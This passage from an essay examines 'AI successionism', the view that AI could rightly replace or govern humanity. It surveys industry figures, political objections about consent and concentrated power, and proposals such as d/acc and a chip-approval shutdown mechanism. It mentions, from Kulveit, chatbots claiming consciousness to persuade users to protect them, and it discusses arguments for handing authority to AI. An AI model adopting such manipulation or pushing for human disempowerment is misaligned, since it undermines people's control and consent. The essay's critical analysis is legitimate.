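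Our descendants may also change until we would no longer recognise them. Samuel accepts that humans will not look the same in a million years, and notes that farming has already reshaped our jaws by changing what we eat. Panickssery can accept slow change as long as each generation endorses the next and gives birth to it. She contrasts the evolution of chimpanzees into humans (in fact, the two share an ancestor) with a story in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and kind, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees would have no descendants, even if the llamas were excellent creatures.

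A participant in the LessWrong exchange said he felt no more attached to humans ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, because neither would be "us". He has a point, since our distant descendants may share few of our values. But a chain of parents and children would connect us to them, and each generation could influence the next. Panickssery also insists that every generation matters for its own sake and not merely as a step towards a better one. If AIs replaced people within a few decades, most of the people between us and those distant descendants would never be born.

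### What evidence of machine consciousness would change

If machines are not conscious, the successionist argument fails at its first step, and people can reject it without appealing to loyalty or rights. On Singer's view, too, a machine that cannot suffer has no interests to ignore.

If we had strong evidence that some machines were conscious, we would have to change how we treat them. Their owners might have to stop deleting them or making them work without rest, and "they are only machines" would become the kind of excuse that Singer attacks. But the evidence would not give the machines a right to replace us, just as one group of people has no right to replace another.

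Such evidence will be hard to find. Alexander notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. But nobody knows whether brain waves are necessary for consciousness or just accompany it in brains like ours. Stronger evidence would be a machine that described inner experiences even though its makers had removed every mention of them from its training data. A theory of consciousness that correctly predicted which unresponsive patients were aware would also help, if it could be applied to machines.

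People may have to decide whether machines should replace humanity before they know whether those machines are conscious. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a future of conscious machines 150, and a future of unconscious machines nothing. If *p* is the probability that the machines are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value only if 150*p* is greater than 100, so *p* must be above two-thirds. But if a successionist claims that the conscious machines' future would be worth 100,000, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent is enough. Anyone who decides by expected value alone can therefore justify replacing humanity with machines that are almost certainly not conscious, by assigning a high enough value to the future in which they are.

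The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Hendrycks thinks even successionists would lose very little by doing so. After another century of research, people might know whether the machines felt anything. If unconscious machines replaced humanity, no one would be left to notice the mistake or correct it.

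## Who holds the view, and the political objections

People can wait for better evidence about machine consciousness only if the companies building AI let them. It therefore matters how many people in the industry would welcome an AI successor to humanity, and how much power they have. Most of the evidence about their numbers and power comes from journalists' impressions, interviews and posts on social media.

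### The symposium in New York

Sigal Samuel attended Faggella's "worthy successor" symposium in September 2025 and described it for Vox. The guests, all invited, included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

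A couple of dozen guests went for drinks afterwards, and they did not all want the same future for humanity. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived. He said that AIs have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

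Samuel concludes that this is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence shows only that at least one researcher at a major company is content with human extinction, and that some people with influence over policy are willing to listen to the case for it. Carson attended without agreeing, so attendance is not evidence of support. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot check how senior the others were. If Faggella was right that most people in any other room would agree with Carson, successionists are rare.

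In a *Wall Street Journal* essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics", David A. Price calls their view "a niche position in the AI world" (quoted on Slashdot) but says it has influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to invent virtual reality, gave Price much the same estimate. This was a guess, though one informed by decades of knowing people in the industry. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote about successionism, did not find it common there either, though she had overheard people say that all humans could disappear as long as something better replaced them.

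Surveys of AI researchers do not fill the gap, because most of their questions are about what will happen, not what the researchers would welcome. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Grace and her colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be, but they gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a successionist had no obvious way to disagree.

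### Labels, investments and posts

Samuel also counts prominent supporters of e/acc as evidence of the view's reach. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. Altman once told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me". But neither man said in doing so that machines should replace people. Tan may simply expect the company to make money, and Altman was boasting about speed.

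Musk's views are less clear. In 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Ginevra Davis begins *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, with this tweet, but she embraces the role Musk feared and suggests that creating a successor might be humanity's purpose. By February 2026 Musk seemed to be moving toward her view. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded from a long interview that Musk was not very worried about whether humans survived, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

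That October, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took him to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples it, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he still had concerns about safety. On 1 December he said on a podcast that he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

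These statements are compatible, because a superintelligence could spread through the galaxy while people went on living on Earth. Still, Musk used to call being a bootloader a misfortune, and now he calls it a possible success. He controls a company that builds advanced AI, so his change of mind probably matters more than the opinions of most of Faggella's guests.

Critics often cite Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, because of a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes, then added that he also wanted to solve humanity's problems radically. He complained that transhumanism is not ambitious enough, because it would change people's bodies without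 changing their souls. Someone who hopes that people will be transformed may not know whether this would count as the human race enduring, so Thiel's hesitation is poor evidence that he wants machines to replace us.

### Handing over control

More people in the industry may be willing to let AI govern humans than to let it replace them. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites a November 2026 Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humans will and should safely hand authority to AI. The evidence included an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

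Amodei denied holding this view, and the evidence for the consensus is thin. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and rival companies had a commercial reason to make Anthropic look dangerous. Mowshowitz traces the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. But Teslo's conversations in San Francisco also suggest that the consensus exists. A handover is much milder than extinction, but the political objections apply to both because both would permanently take away most people's say in the future.

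### O'Sullivan on who gains from inevitability

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that AI companies gain authority by presenting their own choices as inevitable. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". He also points out that many of the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. If it is coming anyway and might kill everyone, the public seems to need responsible experts to build it first, and those experts seem to need enormous sums of money and little interference.

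He notes that forecasts have long put human-level AI between five and twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. He also thinks that private investors will keep the profits if superintelligence arrives, while the public will be left with much of the cost of the data centres, and of industrial policies designed around them, if it doesn't.

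O'Sullivan's best example is the attempt by OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board was supposed to put humanity's interests first, and it removed him because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with their investors' interests. This may be unfair to the employees, some of whom may have thought the board was wrong about Altman. But the episode does show that the board could not enforce its decision, despite its formal authority over the company.

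Speaking to the *Economist* in July 2026, Musk gave an example of the reasoning O'Sullivan dislikes. He put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. Since nobody could realistically stop the technology, he said, it was arguably better to keep building it and hope for abundance. Musk could take his own company out of the race, but he would need other people's help to stop the rest.

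Teslo thinks that people in San Francisco sincerely believe what they say about AI and are not just marketing it. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, she says that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. This counts against O'Sullivan's description of superintelligence talk as a deliberate strategy, but his main point doesn't depend on anyone lying, since a king who truly believes that God chose him can still use that belief to keep his throne.

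O'Sullivan is less convincing when he treats warnings and promises alike. A company that warns of danger may seem important, but it also gives voters a reason to want it regulated, and in 2026 several companies paused profitable work because of such dangers. He also says that fear of superintelligence distracts governments from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose employers use software to time their every movement. This can happen because attention is limited, but a government can both protect those workers and inspect advanced models. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act covers present and future risks.

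### Escaping democratic government

Samuel objects that several technologists she associates with successionism want to escape the control of democratic governments. Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, favour colonies in space, while Thiel and Andreessen favour "network states" or start-up cities, which companies would build and run. One of Verdon's investors, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, is a leading advocate of network states. Samuel adds that these men have become close to the Trump administration, which has helped clear the way for their plans.

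The connection consists mostly of shared people and funding. Someone can want a city with fewer regulations without wanting machines to replace its residents. Samuel's examples include Andreessen and Thiel, whose own statements do not make them successionists. She would need better evidence to show that successionism itself is gaining political power.

Her worry is more persuasive if it does not depend on what these men think about succession. If a few people own the most advanced AI and can move somewhere voters cannot overrule them, they can take risks on behalf of everyone else, whether they want humanity replaced or merely think the risk is worth it.

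### Nobody has agreed to be replaced

In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that if he were not involved in building AI, he would wonder why the people building it "get to decide what happens to me". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) uses this remark to open a critique of people who expect AI to replace or disempower humanity. Altman's remark sums up the third objection, that a few companies are making a decision that belongs to everybody.

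Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes this objection to Amodei even though he opposes handing government over to AI. It says that "no one voted for this" and that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such a technology at all. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its AI model, Claude. They could suggest how Claude should behave, but not whether Anthropic should make it, and the company decided what to do with their answers. Amodei has said on television that a group of elected governments might one day share in overseeing the technology, though he thought arranging this would take years.

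The objection that nobody voted for replacement is strongest against a system that its makers expect to be able to take control, and much weaker against one that drives a car. A developer could reply that nobody voted for electricity or the printing press either. People usually judge an invention after they have seen it, and many would have rejected some of the best ones in advance. This is a good argument against holding a referendum on every new model, but it does not work for replacement. A country that regrets building a power station can vote to close it, whereas people who have lost control to a superintelligence, or died, cannot vote to reverse the decision.

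A 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults gives some evidence of how the public would respond. In it, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and wording affects answers to such questions, but the gap is so large that different wording would probably not put opponents in the minority.

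Kulveit doubts that successionists could ever get consent. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humanity are "force or trickery". If governments were required to get consent, they would have to let the public refuse, and many countries would have to be involved, because American voters cannot agree to a successor on behalf of Nigerians.

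### The fear of central control

Accelerationists answer that somebody would have to enforce the public's refusal, and that governments could use the fear of AI to justify censorship and control. Sutton developed this argument in talks in 2025. He compared demands to pause AI research, limit computing power or control what AIs want with demands to control what people say, where they work and whom they trade with. In both cases, he said, the people demanding control encourage others to fear an untrustworthy enemy.

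Sutton's alternative is decentralised cooperation, in which many people and AIs pursue different goals but trade with one another and live by shared rules. He thinks that most human achievements came from such cooperation and that central authorities tend to abuse their power. He and O'Sullivan both ask who gains when people are afraid of AI. O'Sullivan thinks the companies do, while Sutton worries about whoever would be in control.

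A government that wanted to prevent anyone from running a forbidden program could demand access to every computer, and a ban on dangerous information could easily become a ban on criticism. But a law that applies only to the few companies able to train the most advanced models would not require officials to read anyone's messages or restrict what people say, just as grounding unsafe aircraft does not.

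AI development is also not very decentralised at present, so someone who shares Sutton's distrust of concentrated power should want limits on the handful of companies that own most of the computers it requires, as well as on governments. O'Sullivan suggests ways of sharing power more widely, such as citizens' assemblies that could reject contentious uses of AI, and public or cooperative ownership of important computers.

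### Why the belief might spread

Kulveit argues that successionism spreads because it comforts people who work on AI. Many of them know the arguments that AI could kill everyone, and they are helping to build it anyway. This is painful because most people want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit lists other sources of distress, including sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, and fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. The warnings about AI also conflict with the lesson of recent centuries that technology usually makes life better.

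People are more likely to adopt and repeat an idea that removes this discomfort. Successionism removes nearly all of it at once, because it makes the engineer a hero who is bringing about the next stage of evolution and treats the end of humanity as a success. Nobody has to invent the idea for this purpose, because people combine older ideas, such as Moravec's "mind children" or the expanding circle of moral concern, and the most comforting combinations tend to survive. Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread milder versions, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can persuade its users to protect it.

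He also mentions more common ways to relieve the same discomfort, such as thinking that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" or that the danger is small. His theory predicts that the pressure to find some comforting belief is strongest among people closest to the work and will grow as superintelligence gets nearer. Since successionism is only one such belief, the theory does not predict that most AI workers will adopt it. Researchers could test his predictions by asking people in different jobs the same questions every year.

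The theory cannot explain every successionist. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people expected superintelligence soon, and some people may simply assume that progress is good without having felt the distress. The theory also doesn't show that successionism is false, and Kulveit sets that question aside. A belief that someone holds because it is comforting can still be true. One could also say that people who predict disaster enjoy feeling that they know something important that others have missed, but that would not show that AI is safe.

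Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, for reasons separate from his account of its supporters' motives. One is that supporters often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the succession now likely to happen would be good. His account of their motives is still a useful warning, because anyone drawn to an argument that turns their own job into a heroic mission has a reason to check it again.

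### Other visions of the future

Pope Leo XIV offers a religious alternative in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he writes that people have a duty "to remain profoundly human". Samuel interprets this kind of response as meaning that people should use technology to treat problems such as disease, but not to enhance the species. The Catholic Church teaches that people have dignity because God made them in his image. On this view, a machine could surpass every human ability without making humans less valuable. This gives Catholics a firm answer to Faggella, but it will not persuade people who do not share their faith.

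Samuel finds the response inadequate for another reason. Humans have always changed themselves, so telling people to remain human doesn't help them decide which changes to accept. She wants a new humanism with a view of what our species should become. She discusses this with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, in Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026). Vallor admits that humanists used to deny that animals had feelings or intelligence, and she thinks correcting this mistake has made it easier to see any special concern for humans as outdated. Vallor blames loneliness, exhaustion and the decline of local communities for people's loss of faith in one another. If she is right, rebuilding those communities might do more to weaken successionism than winning arguments about consciousness.

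In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor argues that people have no fixed nature to preserve and must keep deciding what to make of themselves. AI models learn from records of what people have already done, so relying on them too heavily could trap us in old patterns. This view allows for new technology and gives a rough test for it: whether people can still choose how to live after they adopt it. A hearing aid passes easily, and an AI that made all our decisions would fail. The test is less helpful with a brain implant that makes someone cleverer but also changes what they want.

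Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more practical proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He shares the accelerationists' belief that most technology is good, but he thinks AI is different because it could displace humans as the most powerful species. He therefore wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better vaccines, air filters that stop infections from spreading, and software that programmers can mathematically prove secure.

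Such defences would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, and they don't require anyone to trust a world government. They would work best against criminals and moderately capable AIs, but a superintelligence might find a way round them. Buterin hopes that in the longer term people will keep up by merging with machines. Alexander's objection to merging is that a human partner may only make the machine worse.

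In January 2025 he also proposed an emergency measure. Advanced AI chips would keep working only if three international bodies approved them every week. By withholding approval, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. They would have to approve all the chips or none, so a government could not use the system to disable only its rivals' chips. This would answer part of Sutton's objection to central control, but manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into their chips before anyone needed it.
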